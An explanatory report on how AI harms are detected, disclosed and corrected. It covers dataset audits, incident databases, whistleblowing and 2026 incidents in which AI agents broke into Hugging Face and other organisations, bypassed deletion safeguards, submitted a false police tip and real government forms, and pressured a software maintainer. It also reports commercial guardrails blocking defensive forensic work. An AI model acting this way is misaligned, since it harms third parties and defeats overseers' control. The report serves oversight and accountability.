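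Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing the Regulatory Gap*, use "third-party audit" for tests by people who have no contract with the developer. These auditors don't have to please a client, but they usually get only black-box access, which means they can send queries and read the answers but cannot inspect the model or its training data. They can show that a system treats two groups differently, but often not why, and they tend to find only the faults they thought to test for.

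Outsiders can also audit training data when it is public. In March 2022 the nonprofit LAION released LAION-5B, a list of several billion links to images on the web, with captions. Developers used it to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. In September 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory began checking it for images of child sexual abuse. According to Fortune (2023), he was acting on a tip from another researcher, who had looked at the keywords in a public dataset and suspected that it contained such material.

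The Stanford team could find suspected abuse images without viewing them. Child-protection charities keep databases of digital fingerprints, called hashes, of abuse images that people have reported to them. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* explains that the researchers mainly used software that compares an image's fingerprint with those databases, and that a Canadian charity confirmed the matches where it could. 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* reports that they found 3,226 suspected images, of which outside bodies confirmed 1,008. The suspected images made up fewer than one in a million entries, so somebody browsing the dataset would almost certainly have missed them. Fingerprint matching gives only a minimum count, because it misses images that nobody has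 reported before.

The time to notice, from the dataset's release to the tip, was about 18 months. Researchers had already criticised the "dubious curation" of such datasets, as Hendrix (2023) notes, but only in general terms. Fortune reported the day before that specialists in online abuse had thought image generators produced abuse imagery by combining adult pornography with innocent photographs of children, so they had little reason to search the training data.

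LAION took the dataset down before Stanford published. 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being ‘Cleaned’ of Child Sexual Abuse* (2024) reports that LAION put up a version the following year with thousands of links removed. But developers had trained models on the original, and people had downloaded those models. The case at best partly supports the premise. Outsiders did find the problem, but they found it late, and they could find it only because LAION had published its data, which most leading developers don't do.

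### Meta's chatbot rules

Tests can show what a chatbot does, but to learn what the company wanted it to do, journalists usually need documents or people willing to talk. In August 2025 Reuters reported on an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages that set out what the company's chatbots could say. The rules allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", according to the Reuters text carried in Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the rules, as had its chief ethicist.

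A reporter who gets such a document confirms that it is genuine and asks the company to respond to the findings. Those questions alone can lead the company to make changes. Meta removed the passages about flirting with children after Reuters contacted it, and said they had been errors. It had not revised some of the other passages Reuters raised, and it declined to provide the new version, so outsiders could not check what had replaced the old one.

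Reuters gave no date for the rules, but Meta launched its AI characters in September 2023, so outsiders took just under two years at most to find the rules. Before the leak, The Wall Street Journal had reported that Meta's chatbots flirted with teenagers, and Fast Company had reported that some of the sexually suggestive ones resembled children. The leak proved that Meta had permitted such conversations in writing, which made it much harder to dismiss them as a malfunction. In a published letter, Senator Markey urged Meta "again" to keep minors away from its chatbots, so the company had been warned before and had not fully acted.

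Leaks also depend on someone inside the company taking a risk. Many people at Meta had presumably read the rules before someone leaked them, and we can't tell how many similar documents at other companies have stayed private.

### Complaints and screenshots

Civil society groups usually start by inviting complaints from the people affected. They check the complaints against any evidence the complainants have and look for patterns that no single complainant could see. Charities did this sort of work when they built the fingerprint databases behind the Stanford finding from reports they received. This method misses people who, as Smuha noted, do not know that an AI system has affected them.

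Some groups look for harms themselves instead of waiting for complaints. In *Scheming in the wild* (2026), Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London searched the social network X for evidence of scheming, which they define as an AI system covertly pursuing goals that its developers or users do not share. They searched for the names of AI products combined with words people use when a system misbehaves, and kept only posts with an image or a link to a shared chat. They then scored the evidence in each post out of nine, dropped everything below five and removed duplicates. From more than 183,000 transcripts, this left 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026, some of which were only related to scheming, such as a system openly ignoring an instruction. None was catastrophic, but in some cases coding agents got around safeguards against deleting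 files and destroyed users' work.

A user whose files have vanished will probably notice the same day, but recognising the pattern took longer. The study came out in April 2026, about six months after the earliest cases. Shaffer Shane and colleagues think continuous monitoring could produce a signal within minutes, which would be far faster than any other method of outside detection, but nobody yet does this for all AI models.

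They found 4.9 times as many incidents in the last month as in the first, while the number of posts discussing scheming rose only 1.7 times. This suggests that more discussion alone doesn't explain the increase. It doesn't show that the systems were getting worse, because people were also using more AI agents, which would produce more incidents even if each agent behaved as before. As with the Hugging Face break-in, agents that hid their traces well would also be missing from the record.

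Sometimes a user's post alone is enough to make a company fix its product. Shaffer Shane and colleagues mention a coding agent from the software company Replit. People first reported the agent's misbehavior on X, and the attention forced Replit to update it.

### How incident databases are built

Outsiders' findings are scattered across thousands of news stories, and several organisations try to collect them. Sean McGregor began the AI Incident Database as a spreadsheet in 2018, hoping to copy the way the aviation industry learns from accidents. Anyone can submit a published report through a web form. Editors review submissions and group reports of the same event under one incident number. To qualify, an event needs only a plausible argument that an AI system played a part in a harm or near harm.

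The AI Incident Database held 962 incidents and 4,743 reports on March 10, 2025 (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025, *From Incidents to Insights*). By May 2026 it had 6,173 reports (McGregor, 2026, *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*). Its incident ID numbers reached 1618 at the end of July (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*).

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, runs a larger collection, the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, with much less human involvement. A commercial service that processes over 150,000 news articles a day picks out events connected with AI. Language models then sort these into incidents (harm occurred), hazards (harm plausibly could occur) and unrelated events, and merge entries that seem to describe the same thing. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*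 describes this process and notes that the monitor probably covers only a subset of the incidents and hazards that occur. At the start of December 2026, the monitor listed about 19,533 incidents and hazards.

Not all of the 19,533 entries describe harms. One entry dated December 1 is a former OpenAI researcher's warning that superintelligent AI could wipe out up to $500 trillion in asset values. Another is a plan by Nvidia and SpaceX to put a data centre in orbit. A third combines real attacks on Canadian government services with a British test in which OpenAI's models broke into a simulated company network. The software classed the test as harm that had already occurred.

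Human editors are less likely to make errors of this kind, but the AI Incident Database gives every incident one number regardless of its size. In the batch for May to July 2026, a scam that used an AI-generated picture of a missing puppy has one number, and so does the Minab school strike. The batch also gives one number to an Android alert system that reportedly failed to send urgent warnings to millions of people in the 2023 earthquake in Turkey. Editors added that entry more than three years after the earthquake.

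### What the databases miss

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) points out that a raw count of incidents combines how much people use AI, how often a use causes harm, and how likely anyone is to report the harm. If use doubles, growing press interest doubles the share of harms reported, and each use becomes half as likely to cause harm, the recorded count still doubles (2 × 2 × ½ = 2), although the technology has become safer. Daniel Atherton, an editor at the AI Incident Database, told Time that the rise in incidents partly reflects closer media scrutiny.

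Mengesha and colleagues tried their method on conversations in which a chatbot encourages self-harm or fails to discourage it. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. They estimated how many conversations each entry described, which gave a 2025 total of about 10,000 to 110,000. Six of the twelve entries were about individual people, and these alone would not have shown the scale. Nearly all of the total came from the other six, which covered safety tests and broader accounts. One of these drew on OpenAI's own statement about its users.

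The collections also depend on where editors and reporters look. *AI Incident Roundup* describes how Atherton became curious about manipulated media around an election in Kosovo and worked backwards through the local press. At least 15 of the 148 incidents in that batch concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Kosovo probably stands out because Atherton searched its press, rather than because of a special problem with AI. Most other small countries probably have a similar backlog that nobody has gone through. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which examined 1,901 incidents, found that large English-speaking companies get more than their share of attention.

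Another 19 entries in the batch concern errors in legal filings, journalism and other formal records. Invented legal citations are about the easiest AI failure to discover, because opposing lawyers look them up and judges put their findings in public orders. Harm at work is much harder to find. For *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, Ledford (2025) had to search the database by keyword and read the results, and classed only 57 of 721 incidents as directly involving AI's effects on workers. In the OECD's collection, 35 percent of the American entries involving workers were about future threats, against 25 percent of entries overall.

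Slow harms are the least likely to be recorded. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) draws on 1,331 incidents involving children and warns that growing dependency, subtle persuasion and long-term emotional trouble seldom produce an event that anyone can report. Every account in its sample came through a journalist, litigant, regulator or platform, and none came directly from a child.

Even when an incident is well documented, the public record usually lacks the technical detail needed to explain it. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that developers can collect full records of their own systems' failures, while public databases hold mostly high-level descriptions. An outsider can learn that an agent deleted a company's files but not what in its instructions or training led it to do so, and therefore cannot tell whether the fix will prevent it from happening again.

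### Access, terms of service and money

Outsiders can at least query a product that is on sale, which they could not do with the unreleased models behind the summer's incidents. The EU's Digital Services Act gives vetted researchers some access to data from very large online platforms, but Hartmann and colleagues found that the AI Act gives researchers and civil society no data access. Where the law doesn't require access, it depends on the company's goodwill, and the company can withdraw it. Twitter became the most studied social media platform because it let outsiders collect its data freely, but it later stopped doing so.

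Terms of service can make even simple tests risky. Many forbid users to collect a model's answers automatically, reverse engineer the model, or try to get harmful material out of it, and a serious audit may involve all three. A company can threaten to sue a researcher who breaks the terms, or close their account. Even if it does neither, a doctoral student who needs the account for a thesis may decide to study something else.

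Money is also short. The AI Incident Database has become a standard source for research on AI harm, yet *Funding the AIID* (McGregor, 2026) describes the funding the database still needs after eight years of collecting incident reports.

Finding harms is harder outside rich countries. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke et al.) assessed 135 countries and found that fewer than one in five require disclosure of the algorithmic systems their governments use. A reporter who cannot find out whether a benefits office uses an algorithm is unlikely to discover that the algorithm is unfair. Researchers may also test for the wrong biases, because Western work concentrates on race and gender. An audit built around those categories would miss caste discrimination in India.

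### Safe harbours and shared reporting channels

Computer security had a similar problem decades ago, when companies threatened people who reported holes in their software. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Shayne Longpre and colleagues, 2025) proposes adapting the solutions from computer security to AI. Developers would offer a legal safe harbour, a promise not to sue researchers who test in good faith and follow agreed rules. They would also accept reports, in a standard format, of many kinds of flaw. A shared channel would pass each report to every developer the flaw might affect, since a trick that works on one model often works on others.

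Companies have promised not to sue outside researchers mainly where the research overlaps with ordinary security. By 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic, among others, had made this promise to people who reported security vulnerabilities responsibly. Someone who finds that a chatbot gives dangerous advice to teenagers is in a weaker position, because the flaw makes the product harmful but isn't a security vulnerability.

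Shared reporting has made less progress. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, says that plans for the AI Incident Database always assumed companies and governments would contribute their own incident data, but after eight years this has not happened as hoped. Companies fear liability, as Abercrombie and colleagues also argued, and a written account of a failure can become evidence in court. In March 2026 a jury ordered Meta and Google to pay damages in a case about social media addiction. McGregor advises governments to begin with security incidents, which companies are more used to sharing. A more basic obstacle is that companies need a shared definition of an AI incident to report the same things, and according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), none had been agreed as of July 2025.

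These remedies would probably make outside testing more common and speed up the response to it. But a safe harbour does not give anyone access to an unreleased model or a private dataset, so it would do little about the harms that are hardest for outsiders to see.

### Biases in the published evidence

Outsiders' findings are also a skewed sample of harms. One reason, according to *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025), is that companies disclose selectively. In February 2023, users found that Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes became aggressive and threatened them. They needed no expertise to notice this, and Microsoft patched the problem. But Microsoft never published a report on the technical and institutional choices that had caused it, so other developers could not learn from them.

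Casper and colleagues also argue that researchers neglect what is hard to measure. Researchers can fairly easily check whether a language model openly insults a group and train it not to. The same model may still associate that group with worse jobs or lower intelligence in ways that only careful study reveals. Standard tests don't solve this, since Casper and colleagues cite a systematic study which found that many benchmarks meant to measure harmlessness mostly reflected a model's general capability. A harm without precedent is even harder to study because there is nothing to measure until it happens. The space shuttle Challenger, for example, flew nine successful missions before the launch that destroyed it.

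Their third concern is academics' financial ties to big technology companies. They cite research showing that a large majority of computer science academics had at some point received funding or awards from these companies or worked for them, and they compare this with the tobacco industry's influence on health research. The measure is broad, with a small award from years ago counting much like a current salary, and it does not show that any particular finding is wrong. The more plausible worry is that these ties affect which questions academics ask, because those who hope for a company's money or computing power have a reason to avoid the audit that would embarrass it most.

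Incentives can also lead to exaggeration. Reporters need stories, and groups that look for dangerous behaviour depend on funders who think it is worth looking for. *Scheming in the wild* ends by recommending more investment in the kind of monitoring it introduces. The recommendation may well be right, but such incentives are a reason to prefer findings backed by evidence that others can check, such as shared chat links and matched fingerprints.

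### What outsiders find early

Outsiders find harms fastest when a product is public, the fault is visible in a single conversation or image, and the person who sees it has a reason to complain, as with Bing Chat's threats and the deleted files. When the evidence is public but nobody thinks to look, as with LAION-5B, finding the harm takes roughly a year or two. Biased decisions and slow psychological harm take longer to find, if anyone finds them at all, because each person affected sees only their own case.

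An accident during development, or an attack by someone using AI, could quickly cause large-scale harm, and outsiders are unlikely to see either one coming. They usually can't read what criminals ask a model to do, but a company that runs the model on its own servers can watch for misuse. In 2026, for example, Google alleged that a group had used Gemini to build phishing sites for text-message scams. If the group had downloaded an open-weight model and run it on its own machines, no company would have been in a position to notice.

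## How companies, invited testers and staff find harms from inside

A company that runs a model on its own servers can see far more than criminal misuse. It has records of what customers asked and what the model answered, as well as unpublished test results and unreleased models. It can usually also read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes out before it acts. An outside auditor who finds that a chatbot gives dangerous advice can repeat the question a few thousand times to see how often this happens, while the company can search real conversations and count how often it happened there.

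Inside access also helps to explain failures. After its models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI reviewed its training records and found that training had sometimes rewarded models for exploiting their environment when the proper tools were not working, according to Sabin's *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (2026). Nobody outside the company could have found this, and public incident databases usually lack such detail.

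### Why a company may not look, or not tell

Companies may not read the records they keep. A large AI laboratory produces hundreds of millions of transcripts (logs of what a model did in a session), and someone has to decide what to search for and pay for the search. The people best placed to search are often also trying to finish a test or release a product. A company may even prefer not to know about a harm, because it would then have to fix it.

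Companies don't always tell the public about the problems they find. In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system. Executives told staff that April but kept it from the public, partly because the hacker had taken no customer data, The New York Times reported in July 2024.

Companies sometimes have good reasons to withhold details. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) does not name the organisations whose websites its models interfered with, because they asked Anthropic not to and because the details could expose weaknesses in their systems. That is fair to the organisations, but it means journalists cannot ask them whether Anthropic's account is right.

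The law leaves companies a good deal of choice over what they disclose about unreleased models. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, notes that Europe's reporting rules may not cover the internal model that carried out most of the breach. California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state's emergency office summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but exempts those summaries from public records requests.

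### Who noticed the Hugging Face breach, and when

Hugging Face, where developers share AI models and datasets, noticed the breach before OpenAI did. The attack ran from July 9 to July 13, 2026, according to the timeline in Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026). Hugging Face detected it that week or early the next, using monitoring software in which a language model separates real warnings from noise. On July 16, the company described an intrusion by an autonomous AI agent in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). It said it had gone to the police, but it did not know whose model was responsible.

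OpenAI found out several days later. On July 19 its security monitoring flagged unusual activity in its own systems, and on July 20 staff connected that activity with Hugging Face. OpenAI told Hugging Face and the public on July 21. These dates are from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said its security team had discovered the activity internally. That is accurate but incomplete. The attack on Hugging Face had ended six days before the alert, and Hugging Face had announced it three days before the alert. We can't tell how long OpenAI would have taken to identify the victim if Hugging Face had not announced the attack.

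The statement also did not mention that OpenAI staff had seen signs of trouble much earlier. Executives at other AI companies pressed for details, and OpenAI promised a technical report without giving a date, Fortune (2026) reported on July 24. The report came out on August 26. It showed three earlier occasions on which OpenAI might have stopped the tests:

- In late May, an internal team noticed agents getting onto the internet when they were not allowed to. Metz and Stone, in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, date this to about May 26, some six weeks before the attack.
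- On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert about suspicious agent activity. On-call staff looked into it and decided that the evaluation could continue.
- On July 5, OpenAI opened a security incident and repaired some of the weaknesses. It then resumed its cybersecurity evaluations. The leaders handling the incident did not know the significance of what the other team had seen in May.

OpenAI wrote that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". So someone had noticed signs of the problem before there was a victim. But the team that saw them in May did not make their importance clear to the people running the response in July, and the staff who could have stopped the test in June misjudged the alert. Better detection would not necessarily have helped with either failure.

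OpenAI's report says that the chain-of-thought monitoring it now uses would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach (quoted in The Western Journal's *OpenAI Program Escaped, Went on Hacking Spree, Exposed Other Company's Confidential Info*), which is long enough to stop a test. However, OpenAI also says it used what it learned from investigating this incident to improve the monitoring, so this incident should be fairly easy for it to catch. Someone would also still have had to treat the alert as a reason to stop, which the on-call staff did not do in June.

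### Anthropic's searches of its own records

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. Two days later, on July 23, Anthropic began reviewing transcripts and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations. On July 30, it announced that its models had got into the real systems of three organisations, the earliest in April. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Two of the affected organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed anything.

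Hugging Face is an AI company with its own AI-based detection, so it may be much better than the average victim at noticing such an intruder. Anthropic had the evidence in its own cases for up to about three months before it looked, and a competitor's embarrassment prompted it to look.

The first search also missed a break-in. It covered roughly 141,000 transcripts in which Anthropic believed Claude could have reached the internet. In August, staff came across another batch with internet access while collecting material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and was about to investigate the incidents. That batch contained a fourth break-in, from January, as SecurityWeek also reported. A follow-up letter from Rep. Casar's office had asked whether the company could confirm that the first three incidents were the only ones.

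Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a much wider search of about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2 percent. Claude then reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents again, which is a useful check on the method, and no others as serious. But the first scan would have missed any harm that left no trace of internet access, and the review relied on Claude to judge other Claude models.

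### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 was doing an automated exercise in which it invented and carried out tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders. Claude filled in the tip form, writing that it might have information and recalled seeing someone who matched the description. Its instructions prohibited creating accounts, entering personal data or submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms.

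Anthropic found the tip on September 28 and told the police on October 7, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. Anthropic stopped the exercise once it had found the tip. It had taken 72 days to notice the tip and took another nine to report it, 81 days in total. The police, who described the delay as two months, called it "unacceptable". They announced the incident shortly before Anthropic published its own report on October 9, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*.

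The site had marked the tip as spam, so detectives never received it. Narayanan and Kapoor favour ordinary defences of this sort, but this one did not reveal where the tip had come from. Anderson (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* that the police had the tip in their own records throughout and learned what it was only when Anthropic told them. If it had got through, detectives might have spent days looking for a witness who did not exist.

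The October report covers similar cases. In one test, Anthropic asked an unreleased model to fill in a practice version of a government form. Several times, when the practice version failed to open or the model closed it by accident, the model went to the real website and submitted the real form. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact. It briefed the White House and notified each government agency involved, so officials could dispute that judgment even though the public can't.

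Other companies have similar records to review. Anderson notes that OpenAI disclosed six reports of "unexpected or concerning" model behaviour in September. Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue* cites an AI expert who suspects that leading companies have had further incidents that they either did not detect or did not disclose. He could hardly prove this from outside the companies, but the January break-in makes it plausible.

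| Incident | Who noticed | Time to notice | From noticing to public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents reach the internet during tests, late May | An internal OpenAI team | Days | About 3 months |
| Breach of Hugging Face, from July 9 | Hugging Face | About a week at most | Days |
| The same breach, traced to OpenAI's models | OpenAI | 11 days | 1 day |
| Claude models break into three organisations, from April | Anthropic | About 3 months for the earliest | About 1 week |
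| Claude model breaks into a fourth organisation, January | Anthropic, while preparing files for METR | About 7 months | 1 to 6 weeks |
| False tip to Philadelphia police, July 18 | Anthropic | 72 days | 11 days |
| Claude attacks a software project in a UK government test, July | The UK AI Security Institute ran the test and reported it | Under 5 weeks, including disclosure | Included in the previous figure |

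In most of these cases, companies took much longer to notice the incident than to disclose it. This is only weak evidence that companies disclose promptly, because the table can't include incidents that a company noticed and kept secret. None of the incidents came close to the threshold for large harm, so a delay of two or three months did limited damage. The same delay would matter much more with a model that could do serious damage in a weekend.

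### Testers who come by invitation

The UK AI Security Institute is a research body within the British government's science and technology department. AI companies give it access to their models, often before release, and it tests the models for dangerous abilities, such as hacking or helping people make weapons. This access lets the institute see more than outside auditors can, but companies grant it voluntarily. The institute has no legal power to demand a model, read a company's internal records or stop a release.

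In July 2026 the institute was testing Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and the usual cybersecurity safeguards off. During the test, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. It first reported the incident on August 4, according to Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents*, and published a longer account, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, in October.

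For the October account, the institute replayed the scenario with changes. When it told the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, the model attacked just as often, though when asked separately it often said such an attack would be harmful. Someone who had only seen the malicious code arrive could not have learned this. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so it is hard to know whether they would behave as well outside a test. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

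The incident is evidence both for and against relying on such an institute. The institute had nothing to sell, and it published a finding that was awkward for the company whose cooperation it needed. But it had also set up the test that put a stranger's project at risk, so public ownership did not prevent it from making the same kind of mistake as the companies.

The institute's lack of power matters most when a company does not want to be tested. The company can refuse, give access too late to change a release, or leave out the model it is most worried about. Because the institute depends on goodwill, it also has a reason to soften its criticism, although the October account gives no sign of this. Power to compel access would solve part of the problem, but it might make engineers more guarded with testers they now help willingly, and some of the institute's best information probably comes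 from that help.

METR's position is similar, except that it is a private nonprofit. Its agreement with Anthropic covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information with METR. The first term is eight weeks, and both sides have to agree to extend it. OpenAI made an arrangement with METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, and the two published their own report on the models' behaviour on the same day as OpenAI's. These arrangements give far more access than querying a public chatbot, but the companies granted them after the break-ins. If they had invited outside reviewers in May, someone independent might have seen the first warning signs.

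### Staff who speak out

Employees see problems before any invited tester arrives, as OpenAI's internal team did. They usually start by telling a manager. If that fails, they can go to a regulator or a journalist, and some speak out by resigning, as Jacob Coxon did in September 2026. A public resignation gets attention, but it ends the person's access, so their knowledge starts to go out of date.

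In November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Both had models far more powerful than their public ones, and found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

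The article gave the public an early warning about systems it could not test, but it is evidence of risk, not of harm. "Many" could mean a few dozen people or a majority, and readers could not see the test results behind the employees' opinions. The disagreement among the staff is also informative, because people with similar access reached different conclusions about whether the danger was manageable.

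Speaking out used to be riskier. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after the report. The next month, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower law was not enough because it focuses on illegal activity, while much of what worried them was legal.

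SB 53 partly addresses that argument. It bars frontier developers from punishing covered employees who report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, whether or not the company has broken a law. It also bans contracts that forbid such reports. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report.

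The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who notices a problem may have to rely on general employment law. The protection applies to reports made to the state attorney general, federal authorities, and people inside the company with the authority to act, but not to journalists. It would not have covered whoever leaked Meta's chatbot rules to Reuters, and it would not cover employees who talk to Axios.

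The danger must also be catastrophic as the statute defines it. A member of the OpenAI team who saw agents reach the internet in May could have reported it to the attorney general, but would have had to argue that it pointed to a specific danger on that scale. At the time it probably looked like a fault in a test, and the law is less useful to someone who has only noticed something odd than to someone who is already alarmed.

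Protection is broader in the EU, where the whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. The directive applies to contractors as well as employees, and it can protect people who go public if official channels fail or the danger is imminent. Protection still depends on a suspected breach of the Act, so the open letter's objection applies here too. In the United States, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced an AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 that would protect workers nationwide.

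### Whether companies should judge themselves

The argument for giving industry the main role in finding harms is that companies know more, work faster and have better tools than regulators. No regulator could have searched 481 million transcripts in a few weeks, or known which ones to search. Hugging Face used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack, and says this took hours instead of the usual days. A government inspector arriving the following month would have had to rely on Hugging Face's account of what happened.

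The companies also decide who gets the tools. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, which Forlini reports were Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The models' safety guardrails blocked the work because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to an open-weight model that it could run itself, from the Chinese company Z.ai. OpenAI later gave it special access to OpenAI's own models for defence. Industry's tools are a reason to trust industry to find harms only if the victims of those harms can use the tools too.

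Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, credited OpenAI with improving its security but told a reporter that the company's own report "makes the case against self-monitoring better than we ever could". His group campaigns for binding safeguards, so his criticism is expected, but the sequence of events supports it. The staff who let the test continue in June worked for the company that wanted its results. After the breach, OpenAI acknowledged that its stricter controls came "at the cost of research velocity". The prospect of slower research can affect how staff interpret an ambiguous alert, even when they act in good faith.

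In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI instead ran their own safety tests on each other's models, and relaxed some external filters to make this possible. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, but left out the more powerful o3-pro because it did not work with Anthropic's testing software. A competitor has the expertise and the incentive to find faults, but it may go easy on a rival that is testing its models in return. The tests also covered models that customers could already use, whereas most of the 2026 incidents took place in tests before release or involved models that were never meant for the public.

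Trump called September's voluntary accord, which includes internal and external auditors, "morally binding". An auditor that a company hires and can dismiss is in much the same position as METR, and possibly a weaker one, because METR can refuse a job without losing its main source of income.

These cases suggest that companies are good at finding problems once an outsider gives them a reason to look. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic's first search, and the work for METR uncovered the January break-in. Companies did less well when an employee had to decide alone whether a strange result was serious enough to stop a test. So it may make sense to leave the searching to companies but give someone without a stake in the results the power to stop a test. That person would need to understand the test about as well as the staff running it and be on call at all hours. The agents did much of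 their damage at Hugging Face over a weekend, and Claude sent its false tip at 11:27 on a Saturday night.

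## What happens after a harm is exposed

Noticing a problem does not guarantee that anything changes. In June 2026, for example, OpenAI's on-call staff saw a warning and let the tests continue. The second premise of the argument for informal correction is that such failures are rare, because whoever controls a system has enough reason to fix or withdraw it once people know about a harm. Most of the evidence comes from older and simpler systems than today's frontier models. It suggests that exposure is often enough when the system is a consumer product that its owner can switch off with little loss. When the owner gains a lot from keeping the system, correction has often required a court or a regulator, and has sometimes taken years.

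### Forty campaigns against algorithms

In *The Fall of an Algorithm*, Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues (2024) studied 40 campaigns to make an organisation stop using an algorithm that critics thought harmful. The systems included chatbots, hiring tools, benefits calculators and police software, and some used only hand-written rules, with no machine learning. The researchers built a timeline for each from news reports, court papers and social media posts. When they wrote the paper, 24 of the systems had been withdrawn and 16 were still in use.

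The 60 percent is not a success rate, because the researchers picked cases for variety and for how much public documentation they could find, which excluded campaigns that nobody reported. They also counted a system as abandoned if at least one place dropped it. The policing software PredPol counts as abandoned because some cities stopped using it, though records requests showed that its maker still had contracts with dozens of others.

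Johnson and colleagues sort the events into six phases, which can overlap, repeat or drop out altogether:

1. Discovery. The public learns that a system exists, or that it does harm. Pittsburgh began a predictive policing pilot in February 2017, and people found out in October 2018, when the researchers behind it published a paper.
2. Diagnosis. Critics collect evidence, either by testing what the system produces or by finding out who decided what. In Missouri, legal aid groups had home-care nurses fill in assessments to estimate what a proposed formula would do to 1,200 patients.
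3. Dissemination. Critics take their findings to the press, to social media or onto the street.
4. Dialogue. The owner answers the critics, attacks them or ignores them.
5. Decision. The owner, a court or a legislature leaves the system alone, repairs it or ends it.
6. Death. The organisation moves to something else and deals, or fails to deal, with what the system has already done to people.

Most of the withdrawn systems were withdrawn voluntarily by the organisations that built or used them, which supports the premise that harms can be corrected without formal rules. Withdrawals forced by courts or existing regulators took much longer, often several years, and were expensive. In Idaho, where an algorithm had cut disabled people's care budgets, their lawyers spent more than $40,000 on experts and 2,000 hours of their own time to get a settlement.

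Selection probably explains some of that difference. An owner who gives way within a week never gets to court, so judges see the owners who resist. It is also hard to know how many of the voluntary withdrawals happened because of exposure, since few owners publicly explained their decisions. Johnson and colleagues suspect that shareholder pressure or poor financial prospects contributed to some.

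### Tessa, Arkansas and Takaful

Tessa was a "wellness" chatbot that the National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity, released in February 2022. In May 2023 the broadcaster NPR reported that the charity had fired its helpline staff after they decided to unionise, and that it planned to send callers to Tessa instead. Five days later an activist posted screenshots in which Tessa gave her the kind of dieting advice that can trigger an eating disorder. A vice-president of the charity accused her of lying, then deleted the comment when other users objected. Two days after the screenshots were posted, the charity announced that it would shut Tessa down.

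No court or regulator took part in the correction, and a legal process probably could not have matched it. But Tessa had been running for about 15 months by then. The screenshots probably spread so fast because people were already angry about the firings.

Arkansas brought in an algorithm to decide how many hours of home care disabled people would get under Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. Many lost hours they depended on, and nobody in the state could tell them why. One of them wrote to ask officials to turn it off and go back to assessments by people, but officials resisted. Press coverage and campaigning kept attention on the issue, but the algorithm stayed in use for about three years, until a state court invalidated it. The state later agreed to pay $460,000 to three plaintiffs, while hundreds of others with similar cuts received nothing.

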